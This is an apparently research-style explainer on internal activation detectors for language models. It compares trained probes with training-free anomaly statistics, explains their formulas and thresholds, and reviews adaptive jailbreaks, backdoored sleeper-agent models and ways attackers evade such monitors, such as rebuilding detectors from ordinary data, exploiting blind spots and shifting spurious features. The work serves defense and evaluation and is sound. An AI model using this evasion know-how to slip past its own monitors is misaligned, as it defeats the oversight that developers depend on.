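# Trained Probes and Training-Free Statistics as Detectors Inside Language Models: Which Is Harder to Evade?

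## What is an internal detector, and when is an attacker adaptive?

An internal detector scores a text using the numbers a language model computes while processing it, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Google runs such detectors inside Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

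Internal detectors come in two kinds. A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples of what it should catch. A training-free statistic is a fixed formula that measures how far an input differs from ordinary inputs, and it needs no examples of harm. Either kind can perform well against known attacks. It is harder to determine how well each works against someone who knows about the detector and plans around it, but developers need to know this to decide how much to rely on one.

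### Activations, and why a defender would read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that represents a token and computes an updated list, using information from earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports tests on open models including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token at each. That makes about 131,000 numbers for a single token and about 13 million for a prompt of 100 tokens.

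A defender could instead monitor the text, usually by having a second language model check the first one's inputs and outputs. This works, but it is expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. A detector that reads activations adds only its own computation, because the model has already produced the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with roughly 350,000 adjustable parameters, built for Beam, a model with about 501 billion. Running the probe on its own extra processor slowed output by 0.6% when 64 people were using the model at once.

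Another reason to use probes is that they can often detect harmful intent before the model has produced any problematic text, as Khatri (2026) notes in *Undercurrent*. This matters when the model can run commands as well as write. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* starts from the worry that a model might produce harmless-looking output while its internal reasoning is harmful. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. Only tests in which someone tries to manipulate the activations can settle that claim.

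Activations are not always better evidence than text, though. On long sessions in which a model used software tools, the probe from Alfano and colleagues caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor using Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation sample. On short, isolated requests, the text monitors did better when false alarms had to be rare. Reading activations also requires running the model oneself, so a business that rents a model through another company's interface cannot do it.

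### One example of each kind

In April 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a trained probe for detecting what it called sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. One of these models wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024.

The researchers fed this model two short texts asking whether it was a helpful AI, one ending with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded the activations at a middle layer for the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction. The score almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from the others, even though neither text mentioned code,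 years or security.

The method correctly found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the planted behavior, but there are reasons to be careful with this result. The best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well as the probe, so the planted behavior was evidently very easy to detect. Anthropic suggested that the way its researchers inserted the behavior might be the cause. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* later cautioned that these models might be too simple a test. The experiment also included no attempt to evade the probe. More recent probes learn from far more data; the one for Beam used over a million labeled passages.

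The method of Min and colleagues is an example of a training-free statistic. They run 200 ordinary inputs through a model and record the average and spread of the changes in activations from each layer to the next. They then compare a new prompt's changes with that record and combine the differences into one number. They set the threshold at the level that about 10% of ordinary inputs would exceed. The procedure uses no examples of attacks, and the decision comes before the model produces any of its answer.

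A probe's designer assumes that new attacks will resemble the labeled attacks it was trained on, while a designer using a statistic assumes only that attacks will look unusual and that ordinary users mostly will not.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A recall figure means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

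Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and its detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. The detector flags 1,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, and misses the other 10 harmful requests. Only about one flagged request in twelve is harmful, so if the service refused every flagged request, most of its refusals would turn away legitimate users.

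Because harmful requests are rare, developers care a great deal about the false positive rate. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Anthropic reports that its deployed safeguards refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic, which would be 50 refusals in the example above. The rate is that low partly because conversations flagged by the probe go to a larger classifier instead of being blocked outright. Min and colleagues report false positive rates of 12 to 16% in their main tests, or 12,000 to 16,000 false alarms in the example. A detector with that setting might suit a model of doubtful origin, but it would be a poor fit for a busy public service.

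AUROC measures how well a detector separates harmful from harmless inputs across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Anthropic's two-text probe of 2024 reached 0.993, and the best random direction reached 0.953. A weakness of AUROC is that it counts performance at thresholds nobody could use. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones, and its AUROC of 0.962 was the highest of any method they compared. At its stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests while flagging 2.0% of the harmless ones. When the researchers counted only false positive rates below 10%, all three text monitors outperformed the probe.

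Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful behavior and also get past the defense, so it depends on what the researchers count as an attempt. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam and found that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56%. But the attacks pursued 88 harmful behaviors, and for 16 of those at least one successful attempt still went unflagged. That second result is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying.

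### What an attacker controls

The most familiar attacker is a user who writes prompts. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model later processes. Both kinds of attacker control text but cannot set activations directly, so they have to find text that leads a fixed model to the behavior they want and also gets a low score from the detector.

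A supplier who tampers with training has more control. Many organizations download models that others have built or modified, and a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor, which is behavior the supplier chose that stays dormant until a particular pattern appears in the input. ("Trojan" means nearly the same thing.) NIST notes that the pattern has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. Anthropic's sleeper agents were backdoored models that researchers built for study. Because the supplier influences the model's weights, it also influences the model's activations, including those on the harmless inputs that a defender uses to calibrate a detector.

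Training can put the same kind of pressure on a detector as an attacker does, even when no one is trying to evade it. If a developer penalizes a model during training whenever a probe fires, training favors any change that lowers the probe's score. The model may drop the bad behavior, or it may keep the behavior but represent it in a way the probe no longer detects. The developer cannot tell which happened from the score alone. Alfano and colleagues, who are interested in using probe scores as a training signal, list this as an open problem.

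### What an attacker knows

An attacker's control is separate from their knowledge. A user may know everything about a detector if its designers have published it, and a supplier may never have heard of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which studied image classifiers, distinguished attackers who are unaware of a detector, attackers who know the method and how its designers trained it, and attackers who also have its parameters. Public chatbots make a further level important, because anyone can send them inputs and observe the results.

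| Level of knowledge | What the attacker has | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| None | No idea that a detector is in place | Zero-knowledge |
| Method only | The type of detector and how its designers built it, without its parameters or exact data | Limited-knowledge or gray-box |
| Queries | The ability to send inputs and observe a score, a flag or a refusal | Black-box with query access |
| Full access | The model, the detector's parameters and its threshold | Perfect-knowledge or white-box |

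The levels can overlap, since an attacker may both know the method and have query access. The usefulness of query access also varies widely. A developer's test interface might return the exact score, while a member of the public usually learns only whether the model answered.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the detector. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that defenders should plan for attackers who know the detector fully. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and outsiders cannot extract it by querying the system. A probe's exact weights could qualify only if the defender can retrain the probe cheaply and attackers cannot work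 out the weights from its flags.

### Why old attacks make a weak test

Most published figures for detectors come from fixed collections of attacks, usually written with another defense in mind, or none. Carlini and colleagues call a defense's success against such attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Recall measures the average detection rate on a fixed collection, but an attacker can look for inputs that the detector misses and use only those. Random testing is poor at finding such inputs when they are rare. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

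*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested defenses on a fixed set of prompts and then against an adaptive attacker with ten attempts at each harmful behavior. The defenses rewrite prompts or check responses, so they are not internal detectors. On one model, the attack success rate against the best defense rose from 9.7% with the fixed prompts to 45.0% with the adaptive attacker. On the other model, the fixed test ranked two defenses in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on it could have picked the weaker one.

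Much of that increase came from persistence. Without any defense, success on the first model also rose, from 34.0% to 74.3%, and most of the rise remained when the attacker never saw the model's replies. This attacker did not know which defense was in place, so the figures probably understate what a well-informed attacker could do. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection, with the strongest attack succeeding 21.7% of the time in fixed tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones, averaged over several defenses on one model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used far larger resources in *The Attacker Moves Second* and exceeded 90% success against most of 12 published defenses, most of which had first reported rates near zero.

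Good results for internal detectors often don't show that the detectors can withstand adaptive attacks. In the replay that reduced attack success on Beam to 0.56%, the attacks came from an automated tool that had received no feedback from the probe, and Alfano and colleagues say that the figure does not measure adaptation. Anthropic tested an earlier set of probes partly on prompts that outside testers had written against other classifiers, and advised against trusting the results until someone had attacked the probes themselves. Kramár and colleagues, whose work contributed to the detectors now used in Gemini, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

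## How do trained probes and training-free statistics score a model's activations?

A trained probe scores an activation by its position along one chosen direction. A training-free statistic instead uses the activation's distance from the average, taking every direction into account. An adaptive attacker targets a particular score, so how hard a detector is to evade depends partly on how it computes that score.

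In the formulas below, x is the list of activations at one layer for one token, and w is a list of weights. The product w·x multiplies each number in x by the matching weight and adds up the results.

### Probes: a direction from labeled examples

The mean-difference probe is the simplest. Its designer averages the activations of the harmful examples (μ₊) and of the harmless ones (μ₋), and subtracts:

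w = μ₊ − μ₋  and  score(x) = w·x

Anthropic's two-text detector of 2024 was a probe of this type with one example in each class. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that the formula "requires no learning and is closed form", so no optimizer has to search for w. It still requires labels to determine which examples go into which average.

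The two averages also differ in anything else that distinguishes the two sets of examples, such as topic or length. Matched pairs reduce this problem. For their deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio showed Llama-3.1-8B the same 306 facts twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. They read only the activations on the fact itself, so subtracting one average from the other removed whatever the two versions shared.

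The mean difference takes no account of how much activations vary. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in a coordinate that ranges widely among harmless inputs, and by 1 in a coordinate that hardly moves. The smaller gap is better evidence of harm, but it gets half the weight. The remedy is to multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together:

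w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A logistic probe gets its direction by training instead. It converts the score into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

An optimizer then adjusts w and b to push p toward 1 on harmful examples and toward 0 on harmless ones. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log p over the harmful examples and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones. With thousands of coordinates and few examples, many directions separate the training data perfectly, so designers often add a penalty on large weights.

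These methods are closely related. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that if harmful and harmless activations have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression on unlimited data gives the covariance-adjusted mean difference. In that case, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), no other score has a higher AUROC. This guarantee covers only harmful inputs distributed like the labeled ones, and real data doesn't fit the assumptions exactly. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, logistic probes were better at detecting deception and high-stakes requests, while mean-difference probes were better at detecting sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief.

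A logistic probe has a default threshold of p = 0.5, but this can work poorly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that at this threshold, probes on four models flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. To get a particular false positive rate, a developer has to set the threshold on harmless data, as with a training-free statistic.

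### Statistics: distance from ordinary inputs

The Mahalanobis distance uses only the average μ and covariance Σ of ordinary inputs:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The small T means the list is written as a row, so the multiplication yields a single number. When the coordinates vary independently, the calculation reduces to dividing each coordinate's deviation from the average by its usual spread, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root.

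Estimating Σ is the difficult part. A layer in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A sample of 200 inputs can vary in at most 199 directions, so the estimated spread in the other 3,897 is exactly zero, and the formula would divide by zero. *Igeood* (2022) describes one workaround from image classification, the pseudo-inverse, which leaves those directions out of the calculation.

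Covariance shrinkage is another remedy. It blends the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

Σ_γ = (1 − γ)Σ + γτI

Here τ is the average variance of the coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The term τI describes uncorrelated data with the same spread in every direction. Any γ above zero gives every direction some spread, so the inverse exists. Several of these detectors use the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses γ from the sample itself. Other designers add λI to Σ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows that this is equivalent to setting γ = λ/(λ + τ), apart from a constant factor that rescales every distance equally and so makes no difference once the designer has calibrated the threshold.

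Shrinkage also connects the probes. In Σ_γ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), γ = 0 gives the covariance-adjusted probe and γ = 1 gives the direction of the plain mean difference.

Some designers simplify Σ further by using a diagonal version, which keeps each coordinate's variance and drops the correlations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also tried measuring distance only along the directions in which trusted data varies most. This makes the estimate more stable but could discard useful evidence, since Min and colleagues report that the most telling anomalies appear in coordinates that barely vary on clean inputs.

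If ordinary activations were Gaussian, D² would follow a chi-squared distribution, and a designer could look up the threshold in a table. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) argues that the Gaussian model may not suit inner layers, where the data has many dimensions and may form several clusters. It is safer to score a fresh sample of ordinary inputs and set the threshold at the score that, say, 1% of them exceed.

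The token-likelihood filter is a statistic that uses the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a defender can check how probable the actual text was. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the score as the average negative log-probability over the N tokens of a prompt:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | all earlier tokens)]

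This is the logarithm of perplexity, and it is high when the text is improbable. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the filter can add almost no overhead, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) points out that an average over a long prompt can hide a short stretch of unlikely tokens. Suppose 90 tokens in a prompt each have a negative log-probability of 3, and the other 10, which are consecutive, each have 10. The average over the whole prompt is only 3.7, but a filter that averages within windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result gives a score of 10.

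The data used to set the filter's threshold affects what the filter detects. The Gemini work set the threshold at a chosen false positive rate on harmless emails. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the threshold for its windowed filter at the highest value found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that filter passes every request in the collection. It caught all the machine-generated gibberish in its first tests, but because it detects strange text, it isn't suited to catching harmful requests written in fluent English.

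### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two activations. On harmless inputs, they average (0, 0) and vary independently along bell curves, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The harmful training examples center on (4, 0).

The mean difference is (4, 0), so the probe's score depends only on the first coordinate, x₁, even after adjusting for covariance. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe flags inputs where x₁ exceeds 2.33. The training-free statistic is D = √[x₁² + (x₂/0.1)²], and at the same rate it flags inputs where D exceeds 3.03.

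| Input | First coordinate | Probe (above 2.33) | Distance D | Statistic (above 3.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | Flags | 4.00 | Flags |
| (1, 1) | 1 | Passes | 10.05 | Flags |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | Flags | 2.50 | Passes |
| (1, 0.1) | 1 | Passes | 1.41 | Passes |

The probe misses (1, 1), even though it is ten spreads from the average on the second coordinate. The probe gives that coordinate no weight because the harmful training examples were ordinary there. The input (2.5, 0) lies well toward the harmful examples, but the statistic doesn't flag it. Its threshold has to allow for harmless variation in every direction, and a distance of 2.5 falls below it. Both detectors pass (1, 0.1), which looks like any harmless input, so an attack that produced those activations would evade both.

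If new harmful inputs center on (4, 0) with the same spreads as the harmless ones, the probe detects about 95% of them and the statistic about 87%. The gap grows quickly with the number of coordinates. If there are 100 independent coordinates and harmful inputs still differ by four spreads in only one, the statistic's recall falls to about 11%, while a probe with the right direction still detects about 95%. The designer of a statistic therefore has a strong reason to reduce thousands of activations to a few informative numbers first, but choosing those numbers often requires labels.

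Shrinkage stabilizes the estimate but makes the detector more tolerant in the direction where harmless inputs vary least. In the example, setting γ = 0.1 raises the second coordinate's spread from 0.1 to about 0.24. The distance of an input at (0, 0.5) then drops from 5 to about 2.05, while the threshold for a 1% false positive rate drops only to about 2.7, so the statistic no longer flags this input.

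### Pooling over tokens and layers

The activation formulas so far score one token at one layer. A conversation may have thousands of tokens, and a designer has to turn their scores into one decision.

One option is to read only the last token, which can carry information from everything before it. The others combine scores from many tokens and can disagree about the same text. The table below compares four rules on two invented prompts of 1,000 tokens. Every token scores −1 except a single token in one prompt and 20 consecutive tokens in the other, which score 5. The detector flags a prompt if its pooled score is above 0.

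| Pooling rule | One high token | Run of 20 high tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.99 | −0.88 |
| Softmax: average weighted by e^score | 0.73 | 4.35 |
| Highest mean over any 10 consecutive tokens | −0.40 | 5.00 |
| Mean of the 8 highest 16-token windows | −0.63 | 4.81 |

The plain mean misses the suspicious passage because the rest of the prompt dilutes its score. Softmax weighting detects the passage but also flags the other prompt because of one word. Only the window rules distinguish the two prompts.

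Kramár and colleagues mainly wanted to detect harmful passages in long prompts, so they replaced weighted averages with maximums over either single tokens or 10-token windows. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harmless scientific discussions that contain alarming terms. The method keeps the 16-token window of Anthropic's production probe but requires the eight highest-scoring windows to support the verdict together. In biology tests on Llama-3.1-8B, this change alone raised performance from 65.4% to 78.8% on a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On shorter conversations about general high-stakes topics, simpler rules often did as well or better.

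Attention pooling uses a second set of trained weights, separate from those that produce the harm score, to determine how much each token counts. A token can therefore be influential without scoring high itself, which the softmax rule does not allow.

A designer must also decide how to use the model's many layers. Kramár et al. read one layer from the middle of the model. He et al. join the activations of all layers into one long list and train a single linear probe on it. A designer can also score each layer separately and average the scores. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (Min et al.) instead applies a second Mahalanobis distance to the list of layer scores.

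A statistic can use labels in this last step, when scores from different layers are combined. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes a Mahalanobis distance at each layer of an image classifier, then combines the distances using a weight for each layer. The weights come from logistic regression on normal and abnormal examples, as *Igeood* explains. The detector therefore needs examples of what it should catch, even though computing the distances does not require them.

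### How much each detector depends on labels

Detectors can be ordered by the data their designers need. Some need only ordinary inputs, so they have no information about which kinds of unusual input are harmful. Others need both harmless requests and openly harmful ones, such as a direct request for malware. A third group needs examples of attacks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

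| Detector | Data needed | Parts that require training |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from trusted data | Ordinary inputs | None |
| Mean-difference probe | Harmless and harmful requests | None |
| Logistic probe | Harmless and harmful requests | The direction |
| Isolation forest on layer trajectories | Harmless and harmful requests | The forest, on harmless requests only |
| Autoencoder on safety scores | Harmless and harmful requests | Layer classifiers on both; autoencoder on harmless requests only |
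| Paired Gaussians | Harmless and harmful requests, plus attacks for choosing layers | None |
| Mahalanobis distances with learned layer weights | Normal and abnormal examples | The layer weights |

The rows for probes describe the minimum training data. A designer can also include attacks, as He and colleagues did for their biology probes. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examines a detector that needs harmless prompts, harmful prompts and examples from each attack family it is meant to catch. The paper's alternative, Representation Trajectory Verification, uses a Mahalanobis distance and needs harmless and harmful prompts but no attacks.

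The isolation forest in the table comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They store the activations of 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful requests at every layer. For a new prompt, at each layer, they rank all 1,600 requests by their distance from it and average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If those ten are the closest requests overall, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 100 harmful requests came first, followed by those ten, it would be 105.5. The prompt's trajectory is the list of these averages from the first layer to the last.

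An isolation forest then looks for unusual trajectories by repeatedly splitting the data at random and measuring how quickly each trajectory is separated from the rest. Unusual ones tend to separate early. Zhang and colleagues build the forest from harmless trajectories only, but the ranks inside those trajectories depend on the 800 harmful requests. The harmless set also reflects a judgment about harm, because a quarter of its requests were chosen for sounding dangerous.

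Zhang and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker with full access. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it caught 76% of the attacks on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B, while four earlier detectors each caught at most 28% of the attacks tailored to them. This is a good result, but ranks change in jumps, so a gradient-based attacker has to use a smooth approximation of the score. Part of the detector's advantage may come from the difficulty of that search, and a better search could shrink it.

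An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs inputs well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise, so the reconstruction error can serve as a score. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first train a linear classifier at each layer on safe and unsafe inputs. The classifiers turn the activations into a short list of probabilities, one per layer. The researchers then train the autoencoder to reconstruct the lists that come from safe inputs.

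This detector averaged an AUROC of at least 0.97 on each of three models that handle both images and text, against six kinds of attack absent from its training data. Its last stage uses no harmful examples, but its only inputs are scores from classifiers that do. An attack that changed the activations without changing any classifier score would therefore leave the reconstruction error unchanged, however unusual those activations were.

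*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores activations with two Mahalanobis distances. It compresses the activations to 64 dimensions, then fits one Gaussian to those from 8,000 harmless instructions and another to those from 10,000 malicious ones. As the model writes its answer, *TrajGuard* subtracts the distance to the malicious center from the distance to the harmless center. It smooths this score over tokens, averages it over eight layers and raises an alarm if the score stays high for three steps in a row.

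The formula looks like a pair of anomaly scores, but it is close to a probe. If both Gaussians have the same covariance and the distances are squared, the x² terms cancel:

D²(harmless) − D²(malicious) = 2(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + a constant

This leaves the covariance-adjusted mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, it equals 8x₁ − 16, so like the probe it would pass the input at (1, 1), even though that input lies ten spreads from the center on the second coordinate. Liu and colleagues estimate a separate covariance for each group, which allows a curved boundary, but the score still rises with closeness to known malicious instructions, not with unusualness in general.

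Liu and colleagues set their threshold at the level that 0.5% of harmless validation scores exceed. Without any further check, the false positive rate was 18.4% on harmless test questions, many of which deliberately touched on sensitive subjects. A language model that reviewed each alarm brought the increase in refusals down to 1.0%. Calibration on ordinary data controls false alarms only as long as later traffic resembles that data. Liu and colleagues leave evasion by a fully informed attacker as an open problem.

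Liu and colleagues call their method "training-free", which is accurate in the sense that no optimizer fits any weights. But it uses 10,000 labeled malicious instructions, and they used known jailbreaks to help choose its eight layers. An "unsupervised" method is one that uses no labels for which inputs are harmful. A mean-difference probe is training-free but supervised, while an autoencoder fitted directly to the activations of ordinary inputs would be trained but unsupervised. A Mahalanobis distance from ordinary data is both training-free and unsupervised if its threshold is also set on ordinary data.

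Published classifications disagree about HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a direction built from refusal words. Liang and colleagues list it among methods that avoid attack data, while Zhang and colleagues list it among those that need jailbreak examples.

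## Does theory favor either kind against an attacker who knows it?

In theory, each kind of detector is better against a different sort of evasion, and neither is guaranteed to work. A training-free statistic should do better against attacks that produce activations unlike any seen in ordinary use, while a trained probe should do better when the model cannot carry out the harmful behavior without raising the probe's score.

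An attacker can evade a detector only if there are activations that the detector accepts and at which the model still produces the harmful behavior. Without such activations, knowing the detector does not help, and even when they exist, the attacker has to find a text that leads the model to them. The arguments for each kind of detector are about how large this set of activations is.

### Enclosing ordinary behavior

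A linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary and accepts everything on the harmless side, however far it is from any input the designer has seen. A Mahalanobis distance accepts only an ellipsoid around the average activation for ordinary inputs. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe accepts 62% of a square running from −10 to 10 on both axes, while the Mahalanobis distance accepts 0.7%.

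Researchers who study spam, malware and forged images have long debated the same choice between two-class classifiers, which learn from both ordinary and malicious examples as a probe does, and one-class classifiers, which learn only what ordinary inputs look like. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, point out that a two-class classifier must choose one of its classes even for an input that resembles neither. For example, a classifier trained to tell untouched photographs from filtered ones will give a more or less random answer for a cartoon.

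*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes these empty regions as blind spots. They arise because training measures errors only on the training examples. Where there are no examples, either label adds almost nothing to the measured error, so the boundary there is largely arbitrary. An attacker can exploit this, even though it would rarely matter in normal use.

Enclosure removes the blind spots and forces the attacker to imitate ordinary inputs, which may conflict with the attacker's goal. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a malicious PDF, which must still contain a working exploit. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recommends enclosing the legitimate class tightly, because an attacker may be unable to change some features. Enclosure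 also needs no examples of attacks, so new kinds of attack do not make the detector's training data outdated.

*Wild Patterns* notes that enclosure stops inputs in blind spots but cannot stop a malicious input whose features match those of legitimate ones, because no learning method could tell the two apart. Tightening the boundary helps only by rejecting more legitimate inputs. For a language model, how well enclosure works depends largely on the model's ordinary traffic. If security engineers regularly ask it about exploits, some of its ordinary activations will lie close to those of a real attack.

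An input can also move far in one direction without leaving an enclosure that has thousands of dimensions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that are independent and normally distributed. On ordinary inputs, D² (the squared Mahalanobis distance) then averages 4,096, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 4,310, which is 214 higher. An otherwise typical input can therefore lie √214, or about 14.6, standard deviations from the average in one direction and still pass about half the time. At the same false positive rate, a probe that reads only that direction would flag anything beyond 2.33 standard deviations.

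Moving inside the ellipsoid can defeat a probe too, because most of the ellipsoid usually lies on the side the probe labels harmless. In tests on language models, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attacks which got past simple anomaly detectors kept the harmful behavior and also fooled trained probes, fully or partly.

### What secrecy protects

A training-free statistic has no trained weights to copy, but an attacker with a copy of the model and a similar collection of ordinary text can re-estimate its average, covariance matrix and threshold. This requires no labeled examples of harm, so a statistic may be easier to reconstruct than a trained probe.

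*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tests this directly on an image classifier. The detector measured how densely the training images clustered around a new image in the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender built it from 95% of the training data, and the attacker built a separate version from the remaining 5%. The attacker evaded detection just as with full knowledge, without having to alter the images any more.

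The average is particularly easy to estimate. In the example with 4,096 activations, an attacker who knew the spreads and estimated the average from 200 ordinary inputs would overstate a typical input's D² by only about 20, while D² for ordinary inputs varies around its average by about 90. Estimating the correlations takes much more data, but the defender needs that data too.

Trained classifiers are not much safer. In the malware study by Biggio and colleagues, an attacker who did not know the classifier's parameters built a substitute from 100 files, a fifth as many as the defender used for training, and succeeded only slightly less often than an attacker with full knowledge.

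*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports two theoretical results that favor the attacker. First, if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can reverse engineer it efficiently. Second, if a classifier splits the feature space into two sets and at least one is convex, an attacker can find nearly optimal evasions by querying the classifier, without knowing its boundary. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

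Both a linear probe and a Mahalanobis distance are in this family, because half-spaces and ellipsoids are convex. But the result does not transfer directly to a chatbot, because it assumes that the attacker can submit any point in the feature space, while a chatbot's user controls only the text.

Keeping the model private offers more protection than keeping the detector private. Without the model's weights, an outsider cannot compute activations and so cannot calculate either kind of score. This protects probes and statistics equally, but anyone who builds on an open model cannot use it.

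An attacker with full access can usually also compute how a small change in the activations would affect the score, because most scores of both kinds are differentiable. For a linear probe, the gradient is w everywhere. For D², it is 2Σ⁻¹(x − μ), which depends on where the input lies relative to the ordinary average. The rank-based detector from Zhang and colleagues is an exception, but a lack of usable gradients provides only weak security. *Wild Patterns* reports that attackers used a substitute model to easily evade earlier defenses that hid their gradients.

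### Whether the behavior needs what the probe measures

The best theoretical argument for probes also relies on a conflict between the attacker's goals. A statistic responds to any departure from the ordinary, including many that have nothing to do with harm. A probe's designer tries to measure the harmful concept, such as an intention to deceive. If the model has to represent that concept to act on it, an attack that lowers the score enough to pass will also remove the harmful behavior, even if the attacker knows the probe's weights.

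However, training does not ensure that a probe measures something the behavior depends on. It finds the direction that best separates the labeled examples, and that direction may include a feature that accompanied the harm in the training data but does not help produce it.

In an invented example, a model has two activations that vary independently around 0 on harmless inputs, each with a spread of 1. Both average 3 on the labeled harmful examples. The model can produce the harmful behavior only if the first averages 3. The second is high only because the harmful examples happen to be worded similarly. The table gives the share of harmful inputs that each of three detectors would flag at a 1% false positive rate.

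| Average activations of harmful inputs | Probe reading both | Probe reading only the first | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), as in the labeled examples | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| (3, 0), correlate back to normal | 42% | 75% | 55% |
| (3, −3), correlate reversed | 1% | 75% | 91% |

A designer comparing recall on labeled data would choose the probe that reads both activations, but it loses more than half its recall if an attacker finds wording that returns the correlate to normal, and nearly all of it if the attacker can reverse the correlate. The Mahalanobis distance catches the reversed version, because −3 is as unusual as 3, but it does less well when the correlate is returned to normal. Neither change affects the probe that reads only the necessary activation, although that probe scores worst in a standard test.

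Real detectors show signs of this problem. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, a random direction could do nearly as well as the probe, so the probe's high AUROC does not show that the behavior depends on the probe's direction. Biggio and colleagues studied malware classifiers that counted structural keywords in PDF files, and many of those counts could change while the exploit still worked.

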